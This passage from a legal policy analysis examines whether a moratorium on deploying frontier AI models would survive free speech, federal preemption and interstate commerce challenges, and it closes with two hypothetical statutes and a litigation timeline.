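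In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered whether chatbot output is speech. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to its chatbots, took his own life. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbots wrote.

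Conway held that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared it to a beer vendor that the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law restricting its customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The company's lawyers had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words that a language model strings together are speech.

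So Conway didn't hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and the company could have tried again with a better argument. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls even her limited ruling a mistake. The company had no automatic right to appeal, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, and the parties later settled. The first part of the decision may be more useful for challenging a moratorium, because it would let a developer assert the First Amendment rights of millions of customers.

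xAI's suit against Colorado has produced even less law. The original statute required developers to guard against discrimination by AI systems but exempted efforts to increase diversity. xAI argued that Colorado was therefore forcing it to make Grok, its chatbot, express the state's views. It also claimed that the law burdened users' right to receive information, according to Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. The Justice Department joined the case, but National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* reports that its own complaint rested on equal protection. Its intervention therefore doesn't commit the federal government to the view that models are speech.

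The court's order of April 27 didn't address speech either. In *X.AI LLC v. Weiser*, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung (2026) approved an agreement between the parties that bars Colorado's attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after that ruling. xAI must file the request within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, so it still applied after Colorado switched to a narrower statute in May. That statute takes effect in January 2027, and the attorney general scheduled a hearing on the rules for October 26, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

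Even a victory for xAI would only partly help a developer fighting a moratorium. xAI objects that Colorado would make it change Grok's answers, whereas a moratorium doesn't dictate the content of a model's answers.

xAI has brought two other speech cases. One attacks a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it in March but warned that xAI might still win. He treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, although courts have often used a more lenient one for factual disclosures by businesses. xAI appealed.

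A moratorium could run into the same problem if it made developers publish safety reports to qualify for relief. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts from companies rather than judgments on contested issues. Requiring developers to publish a test score would therefore be easier to defend than requiring them to publish an essay on the model's risks to society.

The other case concerns Minnesota's ban on technology that makes realistic nude images from ordinary pictures of people. In September a judge refused to block the ban because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim, and xAI appealed. Courts usually regard even a brief loss of speech rights as irreparable, but a developer that waits until a moratorium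 is about to start risks the same result as xAI.

The next significant ruling on whether AI output is speech may come from an injury suit. FIRE cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In one of them, a widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI from a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

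### The developer's speech or the user's?

Legal scholars disagree about whether anybody is speaking when a model answers a question. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking. In his view, the model has no rights, and the developer isn't speaking because it built the model to produce almost any text and doesn't know what it will write. The user who asks a question is no more the author of the answer than if they had asked another person. Salib would still give AI some protection because it helps people speak, but less than speech itself receives.

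*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) argues that the First Amendment protects AI output. It points out that developers shape a model's answers, for example by giving it written principles or training it on examples of good replies. But its argument doesn't require the developer to have meant every sentence, because users also have a right to receive information and to create their own speech with whatever tools they choose.

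The best precedent for the users is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had ordered the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it burdened the Americans who wanted to read the material, whatever rights its foreign authors had. Mark and Scher reply that a listener can't turn a noise into speech, since a falling tree isn't speaking even if somebody hears it. The comparison is weak because people can ask a chatbot to explain a tax form and understand the answer. Mark and Scher themselves expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model.

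*AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) adds the practical argument that if output isn't speech, the government could decide what AI models are allowed to output. This concern is the best reason to expect courts to give output some protection, but it is much less relevant to a law that delays every large model regardless of what it outputs.

On balance, a drafter should assume that the First Amendment will apply to a deployment ban because of users' rights. The government can still win, but it will have to justify the ban.

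### The *O'Brien* test

David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War and was convicted under a federal law against destroying the cards. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction and set out four conditions that a law must meet if it restricts speech only as a side effect of regulating conduct. The table applies these conditions to two versions of a one-year federal ban on deploying new models.

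| Condition | Models above 10^26 training operations | Models that can explain how to make a pathogen spread more easily |
|---|---|---|
| The government has the power to act | Met, under the commerce power | Met, under the commerce power |
| The law furthers an important interest | Met, if the evidence supports it | Met, if the evidence supports it |
| The interest is unrelated to suppressing expression | Probably met | Probably not met |
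| The burden on speech is no greater than necessary | Depends on the alternatives | A stricter test probably applies |

Mark and Scher note that courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, so preventing a disaster would easily qualify. The government would still need evidence that the danger is real and that the pause would reduce it.

Whether the third condition is met depends on why the government fears the models. Its interest has nothing to do with what anyone reads if it fears that they will break into computers, but its interest is in suppressing expression if it fears that they will spread misinformation or persuade voters.

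The *O'Brien* Court would not strike the law down merely because some members of Congress had wanted to silence protesters. But the sponsors of an AI moratorium shouldn't rely on that. In *Moody*, Justice Kagan used Texas's stated purpose of correcting bias on social media as evidence that the state wanted to change speech. Congress should keep complaints about biased chatbots out of the moratorium's findings. It should also avoid triggers like the capacity to deceive humans, which appears in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

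The Court has since explained that the fourth condition bars the government from burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but doesn't require it to choose the least restrictive means. A compute threshold is still weak on this condition because it treats a model for writing poetry like a model for designing viruses. If the drafter exempts poetry models, the law distinguishes between subjects, and a court may apply strict scrutiny. Exempting any model that scores below a limit on a hacking test would avoid that problem, because the test measures what the model can do to a computer.

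### TikTok and age checks

Two Supreme Court decisions from 2025 show how much room intermediate scrutiny now gives the government.

*TikTok v. Garland* concerned a law that banned TikTok, an app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress's reason for the law, stopping China from collecting users' data, was unrelated to content. The justices unanimously upheld the law. They deferred to Congress's predictions about what China might do with the data and didn't require Congress to try milder measures first. Congress also didn't have to cover other companies that collected similar data, since it may address one part of a problem at a time.

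Congress had also worried that China would manipulate what users saw, which is much closer to a concern about speech. The Court found that Congress would have passed the law over its data concerns alone. Mixed motives therefore won't necessarily defeat an AI moratorium, but each justification that concerns what models tell people makes the government's case harder.

The government shouldn't rely too heavily on the TikTok decision. The Court emphasized that its ruling was narrow and that TikTok was under the control of a foreign adversary, which isn't true of OpenAI or Anthropic. TikTok could also avoid the ban through a sale. A blanket moratorium gives developers no similar way to avoid it. A relief clause would, which is an advantage as long as the official who applies the clause has limited discretion.

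In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. The law applies only if more than a third of a site's material is sexual and harmful to minors, so it depends on content. Six justices nevertheless applied intermediate scrutiny. They reasoned that children have no right to see such material and that the age check burdened adults only incidentally. Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, would have applied strict scrutiny because adults have a right to the same material.

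*Paxton* might help the government defend a pause based on what a model can explain, but only if the explanations are unprotected. Technical information is usually protected, even when it's dangerous. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let murder victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded for purposes of the lawsuit that it intended to help criminals, which no AI developer would do. *Paxton* also differs because adults could still see the material after proving their age, whereas a deployment ban would keep everyone from the model.

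### A pause based on what a model can explain

The second ban in the table would probably face strict scrutiny, because it applies to a model based on the information the model can give people. The government's best precedent would be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A human rights group wanted to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two foreign organizations that the United States had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court applied a demanding test because the law restricted what the group could teach, but it upheld the law without requiring proof that the lessons would lead to a particular attack.

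Mark and Scher think the same reasoning would work for AI and biological weapons, and less well for the more abstract risk of losing control of AI. But *Holder* concerned help given directly to known terrorist organizations, whereas most people who would use a new model are students, programmers and office workers. The Court also said it wasn't deciding whether Congress could restrict independent speech.

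The government's interest in preventing a pandemic is compelling, so the case would depend on whether the ban is narrowly tailored. A developer would argue that the government doesn't need to ban a whole model over one kind of answer when a filter could block that answer. The government would need evidence that users can get around the filter, or that the developer plans to publish the weights, since anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Without that evidence, the ban would restrict far more speech than necessary.

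A drafter who wants to use danger as the trigger should therefore describe actions where possible, such as breaking into a protected computer or running laboratory equipment without supervision. With pathogens, though, the harm may come from the model's explanation itself. It is safer to use compute as the trigger for the whole pause and put the pathogen test in the relief clause, where it determines only which models may leave the pause early. A court might still apply strict scrutiny to that clause, but it could strike the clause down and keep the rest.

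### Is a temporary ban a prior restraint?

The rule against prior restraints is even harder to satisfy than strict scrutiny. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused to block publication, and Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin thought that an article explaining the hydrogen bomb met that test, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher know of no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

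Calling the ban temporary wouldn't help. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), a judge had stopped the press from reporting some details of a murder case until the court chose a jury. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional even though it was temporary, noting that the press needs to report news promptly. A developer could make the same argument about a model that may be nearly obsolete in a year.

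The form of the moratorium matters more than its length. A classic prior restraint is an order against particular speech, while a blanket statute sets a general rule and punishes violators. A court might still treat the two alike, as Mark and Scher fear. But the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the TikTok law, which would have shut down an entire platform, and it should apply the same scrutiny to a content-neutral pause on new models.

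A relief clause is more clearly a prior restraint if deployment is speech, but the government can defend it with firm standards and quick decisions.

A suspension order comes closest to what the government tried with the Pentagon Papers, since an official forbids one company to release one model. If the official acts because the model escaped from a test, the order concerns conduct and should survive. If the official acts because the model gives people dangerous information, the order may have to meet Stewart's standard. A laboratory test confirming that the information works would help show that the danger isn't speculative.

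### Leaving existing models available

Most proposed moratoria would leave today's models on the market. This helps the government under intermediate scrutiny, because a content-neutral restriction should leave people other good ways to communicate. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media, partly because it cut them off from so much of public life. A pause on new models would take away much less, since users could still ask existing chatbots about medicine or get their help with a novel.

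OpenAI has already cited *Packingham* on behalf of a user. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the company to suspend the account of a man accused of stalking. The Gold Report's *Big Tech Takes a Surprising Stand for Free Speech* reports that the judge didn't consider the company's First Amendment argument. The order was temporary and the judge had heard only one side, so it has little value as a precedent.

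Leaving existing models available wouldn't justify a prior restraint on a new one. The government couldn't have justified blocking the Pentagon Papers by pointing out that the newspapers could still sell old issues. Developers would also argue that older models are no real substitute for users because they can't do what the new one can, such as finding an error in a long mathematical proof.

That argument would become stronger as the pause went on. Most users would hardly notice a chatbot that was a year old, but after five years they might have access only to models that don't know about recent laws, medicines or wars. A drafter can reduce the problem by letting developers update the information in existing models, as long as the updates don't make the models more capable at dangerous tasks.

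## Defending a state or local moratorium against preemption

Federal law can still preempt a state moratorium that survives a free speech challenge, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Both federal and state law can preempt a city or county moratorium.

Higher law can displace lower law in three ways. Express preemption applies when a federal statute says which state laws it overrides. LawAI notes, for example, that the federal statute on medical devices forbids states to set requirements for a device that differ from the federal ones. Conflict preemption applies when nobody can obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected state-law claims that makers of generic drugs should have strengthened their warnings, because federal rules required them to copy the brand-name label. Field preemption applies when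 Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that states can't add even rules that agree with the federal ones. Courts have applied it to interstate wholesale electricity sales.

As of December 2026, Congress had passed no statute on the safety of frontier models, so a challenger would have little federal law to rely on. But Congress could pass one while a state moratorium was in force. A state should plan for that, and California's experience with nuclear power shows how.

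### How California kept its nuclear moratorium

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level radioactive waste. Two utilities sued, and they had a good argument, because Congress had given the federal government authority over the safety of nuclear plants.

In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that federal law occupied the field of nuclear safety and said that a state moratorium based on safety would be invalid. But Congress had left states their traditional authority over the need for power plants and their cost. California argued that a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for a plant that produced no electricity. The Court accepted this as an economic reason and upheld the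 moratorium.

The Court also declined to look for a hidden motive, because legislators vote for a bill for many different reasons and a state that wanted to stop nuclear plants could refuse each one on economic grounds anyway. The utilities argued that the moratorium obstructed Congress's aim of promoting nuclear power, but the Court answered that Congress hadn't meant to promote it "at all costs". Four decades later, the federal government still had no permanent site for the waste.

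*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) left the question of motive less settled. Virginia had banned uranium mining, and a company wanted to mine the country's largest known deposit. Federal law regulates how companies process the ore and store the radioactive waste, but not mining on private land. The company argued that Virginia had banned mining only because it feared the dangers of processing and storage.

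The Court upheld the ban six to three, without a majority opinion. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three justices, refused to examine why Virginia's legislators had voted as they did. If motive mattered, he reasoned, the same ban could be valid in one state and invalid in another. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two colleagues upheld the ban because Congress hadn't regulated this kind of mining, but they thought Gorsuch's discussion of motive went further than the case required. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting with two others, would have struck down a mining ban whose real purpose was to control radiation from processing and waste.

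If Congress took over regulating the safety of frontier models and left jobs and consumer protection to the states, a state could defend its pause as a way to protect workers. Under Gorsuch's approach, a sponsor's speeches about rogue AI wouldn't matter, but under Roberts's, a court might hold the law preempted because of them. A drafter should assume that a court will consider the speeches.

The economic reason for a moratorium also has to fit its terms. California's reason fit because the moratorium would end once the waste problem was solved. A threshold of 10^26 training operations would be much harder to explain as protection for call-center workers, since a smaller and cheaper model might replace just as many of them.

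### Fort Collins and Maui

In November 2013 voters in Fort Collins, Colorado, approved a five-year moratorium on fracking, which extracts oil and gas by breaking rock with high-pressure fluid. An industry association sued, and in 2016 the Colorado Supreme Court struck the moratorium down because it conflicted with the state's system for regulating oil and gas. Colorado wanted companies to produce oil and gas under statewide rules, and the moratorium would have left those rules with nothing to regulate in Fort Collins for five years. This conflict was enough to preempt the moratorium even though state law didn't expressly forbid local pauses and the court didn't think the state had taken over all regulation of oil and gas.

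The city defended its moratorium as a time-out to study the effects of fracking. The court thought five years was too long for that argument, but left open whether a much shorter pause could survive. A six-month pause on AI deployment would therefore be easier for a city to defend than a five-year one, especially if the state had already set conditions for releasing models.

Federal and state law each preempted part of Maui's moratorium on genetically modified crops. Voters approved the moratorium in 2014, and it would have lasted until the county studied the crops' effects and its council voted to lift the ban. Seed companies sued. In *Atay v. County of Maui* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the federal Plant Protection Act expressly preempted the ban for experimental crops that the Agriculture Department still regulated as possible plant pests. The act didn't cover modified crops that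 the department had already cleared for sale, but the court held that Hawaii's agricultural laws barred counties from banning them.

The ordinance's statement of purpose helped the companies. The federal act displaces local rules meant to control plant pests or noxious weeds, and the ordinance's stated aim was to stop modified plants from spreading. So motive can matter even under an express preemption clause, if the clause refers to a law's purpose. The drafter of a local moratorium should read any such clause before writing the findings.

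### What one state can do to a national product

Courts read Congress's power over interstate commerce as a limit on what states can do, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that limit easier for states to meet. California voters had banned the sale of pork from farms that confined breeding pigs in pens too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on out-of-state farmers. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in other states.

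All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that have large effects beyond the state's borders. A state still can't favor its own businesses over outsiders. Six justices also kept the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. California won five to four, even though five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of those five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, voted for California because she thought judges couldn't weigh the cost of pork against voters' moral objections to cruelty.

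The ruling helps a state that wants to stop companies from offering new frontier models to its residents. The state can apply the ban to every developer, wherever it is based. It could probably also ban the sale of models trained in another state with more than 10^26 operations, just as California banned the sale of pork from pens in Iowa. But it shouldn't write that "no developer may deploy a covered model". Read literally, that would forbid a Texas company from selling access to a customer in Ohio, and Gorsuch distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state.

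A developer's better argument is that it can't withdraw a model from just one state. The Supreme Court struck down Arizona's limit on train length in 1945 because the limit forced railroads to break up long trains or run shorter ones far beyond Arizona. The developer would compare its model to a train that serves the whole country. It could point out that Anthropic disabled two models for everyone in June 2026 because it couldn't quickly identify foreign users.

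The state could answer that online sportsbooks already check which state a customer is in. The statute should accept reasonable location checks and give developers several months to build them. Some residents would evade the checks, but a statute that allows a little evasion is safer in court than one a company can obey only by shutting down nationwide.

The local benefit may be harder to prove than the burden. If Vermont paused a model because it might help someone start a pandemic, Vermonters would gain very little, since that person could use the model in Nevada. A state would find it easier to prove a local benefit if its moratorium targeted harms that its own ban could prevent, such as automated fraud against its residents or sudden layoffs in its public services.

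A ban on building data centers raises few of these problems. The construction takes place inside the state, as do the demands on water and power lines, which states routinely regulate. New York's pause on data center permits, for example, doesn't depend on where a data center's customers live. A state would run into legal trouble if it exempted data centers that served only its own residents, since the Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's ban on other states' garbage in 1978 for similar favoritism. But a construction ban also accomplishes less, because companies can build in a neighboring state and sell the resulting model to the first state's residents.

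### Why the executive order can't displace a state pause

In December 2025 Congress left a ban on state AI laws out of its annual defense bill. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) calls this the White House's second major defeat of the year in its effort to override those laws through Congress. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation.

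Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the Justice Department's task force in a January memo, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful.

The order doesn't invalidate any state law. A president can tell federal lawyers to sue, but only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can displace a valid state law. State AI laws therefore remain enforceable until a court rules against them, as The National Law Review's *Executive Overreach or Innovation Savior?* (2025) explains. The article cites *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), in which the Supreme Court stopped the attorney general from using a federal drug law against doctors who prescribed lethal drugs under Oregon's assisted suicide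 law, because Congress hadn't clearly given him that power. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* makes the same point by contrasting the task force with the Clean Air Act, in which Congress itself restricted state rules on emissions from new cars.

The task force could challenge any kind of state pause, whether on training, deployment or data centers. The order's exemption for data center laws limits only the legislation that White House advisers were to propose to Congress, not the task force's lawsuits. The Center for American Progress argues that the order breaks the administration's promise to leave data center laws alone.

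Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) predicts that the task force's likely theories will face significant obstacles. One complaint in the order is that states regulate beyond their borders, but after *Ross* that isn't enough by itself to defeat a law. The Justice Department's case against Colorado rested on equal protection, so it didn't test this theory.

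The argument from existing regulations is even weaker against a pause. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law could displace laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it, according to Broadband Breakfast. The executive order had asked the commission to address state laws that make models alter truthful answers, on the theory that this deceives consumers, but a moratorium doesn't make a model alter its answers. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, which might affect the reports a state demands under a relief clause but not the pause itself.

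The administration can still put pressure on states. The order would deny some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The National Law Review doubts that this is constitutional, because conditions on federal grants must relate to the purpose of the grant and can't amount to coercion. It is easier to send a letter, as the White House did in February 2026, when it told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

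### The three-year proposal in Congress

A federal statute would be a much greater threat to a state moratorium. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. For three years, it would bar states and local governments from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and Congress could renew the bar.

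The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. A state ban on training would clearly be invalid. A ban on a developer's internal use of an unreleased model probably would be too, because that use also happens before deployment.

But the draft preserves state laws that apply "upon or after" deployment, including laws on deployment, distribution and use. So a state could still forbid developers from offering new models to its residents or publishing the weights. The exception doesn't limit how strict such a law may be.

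The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced in July, has a narrower preemption clause, covering only risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, none of which is a moratorium.

| State measure | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Displaced for three years | Probably survives |
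| Ban on internal use before release | Probably displaced for three years | Probably survives |
| Blanket ban on deployment in the state | Survives | Probably survives |
| Deployment ban with relief for models that pass outside tests | Ban survives; testing rules doubtful | Ban probably survives; testing and approval rules displaced |
| Ban on building data centers | Probably survives | Survives |

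The fourth row complicates the use of a relief clause. The FRONTIER Act's definition of auditing includes any requirement, tied to catastrophic risk, that a developer obtain "approval" before releasing a model. A state that excused models with good test results would impose such a requirement, while a ban on all new models would not. Under the June draft, a developer could similarly argue that pre-release tests regulate its decision about whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

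If a court struck down only the relief clause, it would have to decide whether the legislature would have wanted the ban without that clause. Drafters should settle this in the statute, for instance by providing that the ban continues as a blanket ban for six months while the legislature writes a new clause.

A developer would attack the blanket ban too. The FRONTIER Act preserves state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no duties on developers concerning a model's "release", and a ban on release seems to impose one. The state would reply that this language only limits an exception, and that a ban isn't a rule about disclosure, audits or reporting in the first place. The developer could add that a state pause obstructs a federal scheme in which a model stays available unless the Secretary of Commerce suspends it. The nuclear case would help the state, since Congress may want an industry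 to grow without forcing every state to accept its products.

Data center bans are safest from preemption if they apply to every large data center. Both proposals protect state laws of general application, but LawAI found very little agreement about what that phrase means for AI. A ban on buildings that use more than 20 megawatts is easier to defend as a general law than a ban on buildings "used to train AI models".

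Safety groups objected to the June draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called preemption a "generational mistake" that would stop states from responding to new harms. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but thinks its preemption would make it harmful overall.

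Industry groups want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, argued at a conference in December that conflicting state requirements could drive smaller companies out of some states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports Utah legislator Doug Fiefia's reply that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia was criticizing the FRONTIER Act, but the three-year limit comes from the June draft. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, as introduced, has no end date, so it could outlast almost any moratorium.

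Trahan's proposed revision would let more protective state laws stand, but her office had not released the full text by late November. A state would argue that a moratorium is more protective than a duty to publish safety plans. A developer might answer that the moratorium keeps people on older models that are easier to misuse. The revised bill should therefore specify who compares a state law with the federal one, and how.

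## A worked example: one frontier deployment moratorium in two forms

Congress could pause the deployment of new frontier models for a year with no exceptions, or it could let an agency exempt individual models. The two acts below are hypothetical and differ only on that point.

> **Version A (illustration)**
>
> (a) For 12 months after enactment, no person may deploy a covered model.
>
> (b) "Covered model" means an AI model whose training, including reinforcement learning, took more than 10^25 operations, and that its developer had not released to the public before enactment.
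>
> (c) "Deploy" means to give anyone outside the developer access to a model or its weights.
>
> (d) The Attorney General may sue a person who violates subsection (a) for a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day.

> **Version B (illustration)**
>
> Subsections (a) to (d) are the same as in Version A.
>
> (e) The Director of AI Testing shall exempt a covered model from subsection (a) for good cause, and shall decide each application within 60 days. Good cause means test results showing that the model stays within limits the Director has published on (1) breaking into computers and (2) helping people make biological weapons.
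>
> (f) A developer may ask a federal district court to review a refusal. A missed deadline counts as a refusal.

The threshold is 10^25 operations because 10^26 would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Version B's relief clause is cruder than one modeled on *Freedman* because it requires the developer, rather than the Director, to go to court after a refusal.

### Filing the suit

Suppose the president signs one of these acts on March 1. A developer has spent $1 billion training a covered model and planned to release it on March 15. In February it let 500 outside customers try the model. The developer sues, and 200 of those customers, mostly medical researchers and programmers, join the suit because they want to keep using the model.

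The developer needs to file two cases, and the claim for compensation has to come first. Most claims for compensation from the United States belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can't block a statute. Under a law dating from 1868, that court can't hear a claim if the plaintiff already has a suit pending elsewhere on the same facts, and the Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in 2011. So the developer files its takings claim on March 5. On March 8, the developer and the users sue in federal district court to block the act.

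They immediately ask for a preliminary injunction. According to Justia's summary of *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a plaintiff must be likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. The balance of hardships must also favor the plaintiff, and the injunction must be in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's sonar training off southern California because it might injure whales and dolphins. A trial judge ordered the Navy to switch off sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court lifted that restriction. It held that a mere possibility of harm isn't enough to justify such an order, and that even likely harm to the animals couldn't outweigh the need to train crews against quiet submarines. It also faulted the lower courts for not deferring to senior officers'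 specific predictions.

The government would file similar statements from intelligence officials about what new models can do. The developer could answer that the Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years and wanted to continue, whereas here the government is changing the status quo. That answer is stronger if no official has tested the developer's model.

The developer also has to show irreparable harm, and lost money usually doesn't qualify. It would lose perhaps $150 million a month in sales. Even if the act turned out to be invalid, the government's immunity from damages suits would generally prevent the developer from recovering that money, and some courts treat unrecoverable losses as irreparable. The users have an easier argument if deployment is speech, because a judge will then usually presume irreparable harm.

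Justice Ginsburg argued in her *Winter* dissent that a plaintiff with a very strong case should be able to get an injunction on a smaller showing of harm. The Ninth Circuit still uses a version of this sliding scale, so a developer based in San Francisco would probably sue there.

Even so, the judge would probably refuse to block either version, given the security evidence and the unsettled law on AI and speech. The developer has a better hardship argument under Version A, because under Version B the judge can tell the developer to apply to the Director and come back in 60 days.

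### Whom an injunction would protect

Until 2025, a judge who granted an injunction might have stopped the government from enforcing the act against anyone. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), by six to three, that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave federal courts in 1789. The case arose after three trial judges blocked President Trump's order on birthright citizenship nationwide. The majority reasoned that federal courts may use only the kinds of remedy that English courts of equity used at the founding, and that those courts generally protected only the parties to a case. A judge may still give the plaintiffs "complete relief", even if other people also benefit.

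An order forbidding the government from fining the developer for releasing its model would give the developer complete relief. Every customer would also benefit, but rival developers would still have to wait. The users have the best speech claim but would get the narrowest order. If only they won, the judge could protect them fully by forbidding fines for serving those 200 people.

A class action could reach further. Federal rules require a class to be too large for everyone to join the suit individually. Five or six frontier developers would not meet that requirement, but several million users would. CBS News' *1 year after Supreme Court limited use of nationwide injunctions* (2026) reports that lawyers filed a class action against the birthright citizenship order within hours of the *CASA* decision. Less than two weeks later, a New Hampshire judge provisionally approved a class of all affected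 babies and blocked the order for them. A class of would-be users of frontier models would be harder to defend, because the rules also require the class to share common questions and the named plaintiffs' claims to be typical, and a programmer and a hospital want different models for different reasons.

Broad orders have become rarer since *CASA* but haven't disappeared. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counts 34 cases with nationwide injunctions in the five months before the decision and 16 new ones in the following year. Of the original 34 injunctions, 14 were still in effect a year later. The count covers executive branch policies, and judges may be more reluctant to block an act of Congress.

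### Attacking the whole act

The developer could bring a facial challenge, but the Supreme Court called such challenges "hard to win" in *Moody*. AEI's *NetChoice and the Art of the Facial Challenge* explains that they often invite judges to speculate about what a law covers and how officials will enforce it, which judges dislike.

To challenge Version A as a whole, the developer would need evidence about every kind of model it covers, and the developer may know little about a rival's robots.

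Some judges have accepted facial claims since *Moody*. Lawfare cites a trial judge who endorsed one against a Mississippi law on age checks for social media. But in 2025 an appeals court set that ruling aside because the judge hadn't worked through everything the law covered, and the trade association then narrowed its claim to some of its members. A facial claim is also less useful to a developer since *CASA*, because the injunction will normally protect only the plaintiffs anyway. The developer should therefore concentrate on its own model.

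Version B is more exposed to a facial attack than Version A in one respect. If deployment is speech, *Lakewood* lets a developer challenge the Director's discretion without first applying for release.

### Twelve months is a short time in court

Three suits by xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, suggest how quickly a trial court might act. In Minnesota, a judge denied a preliminary injunction 39 days after the company sued, according to AI Challenge Watch, and the company appealed the same day. In California, the company sued on December 29, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, and the judge ruled in March. The Colorado court acted fastest, suspending enforcement by agreement 18 days after the company sued, based on the dates in National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

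Appeals take longer. The Supreme Court took three and a half months in *CASA* (March 13 to June 27, 2025) even though it was deciding an emergency application about remedies alone, according to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* The tariff case moved exceptionally fast for a full decision. Importers sued in April 2025, the justices heard argument in November, and they ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) on February 20.

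| Stage | Likely date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Suit to block the act | March 8 | Assumed |
| Ruling on the preliminary injunction | Mid-April to mid-May | xAI's suits in Minnesota and California |
| Final judgment in the trial court | Late August at the earliest | Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic, less than six months after it sued |
| Decision on an expedited appeal from the injunction ruling | September to November | Estimate |
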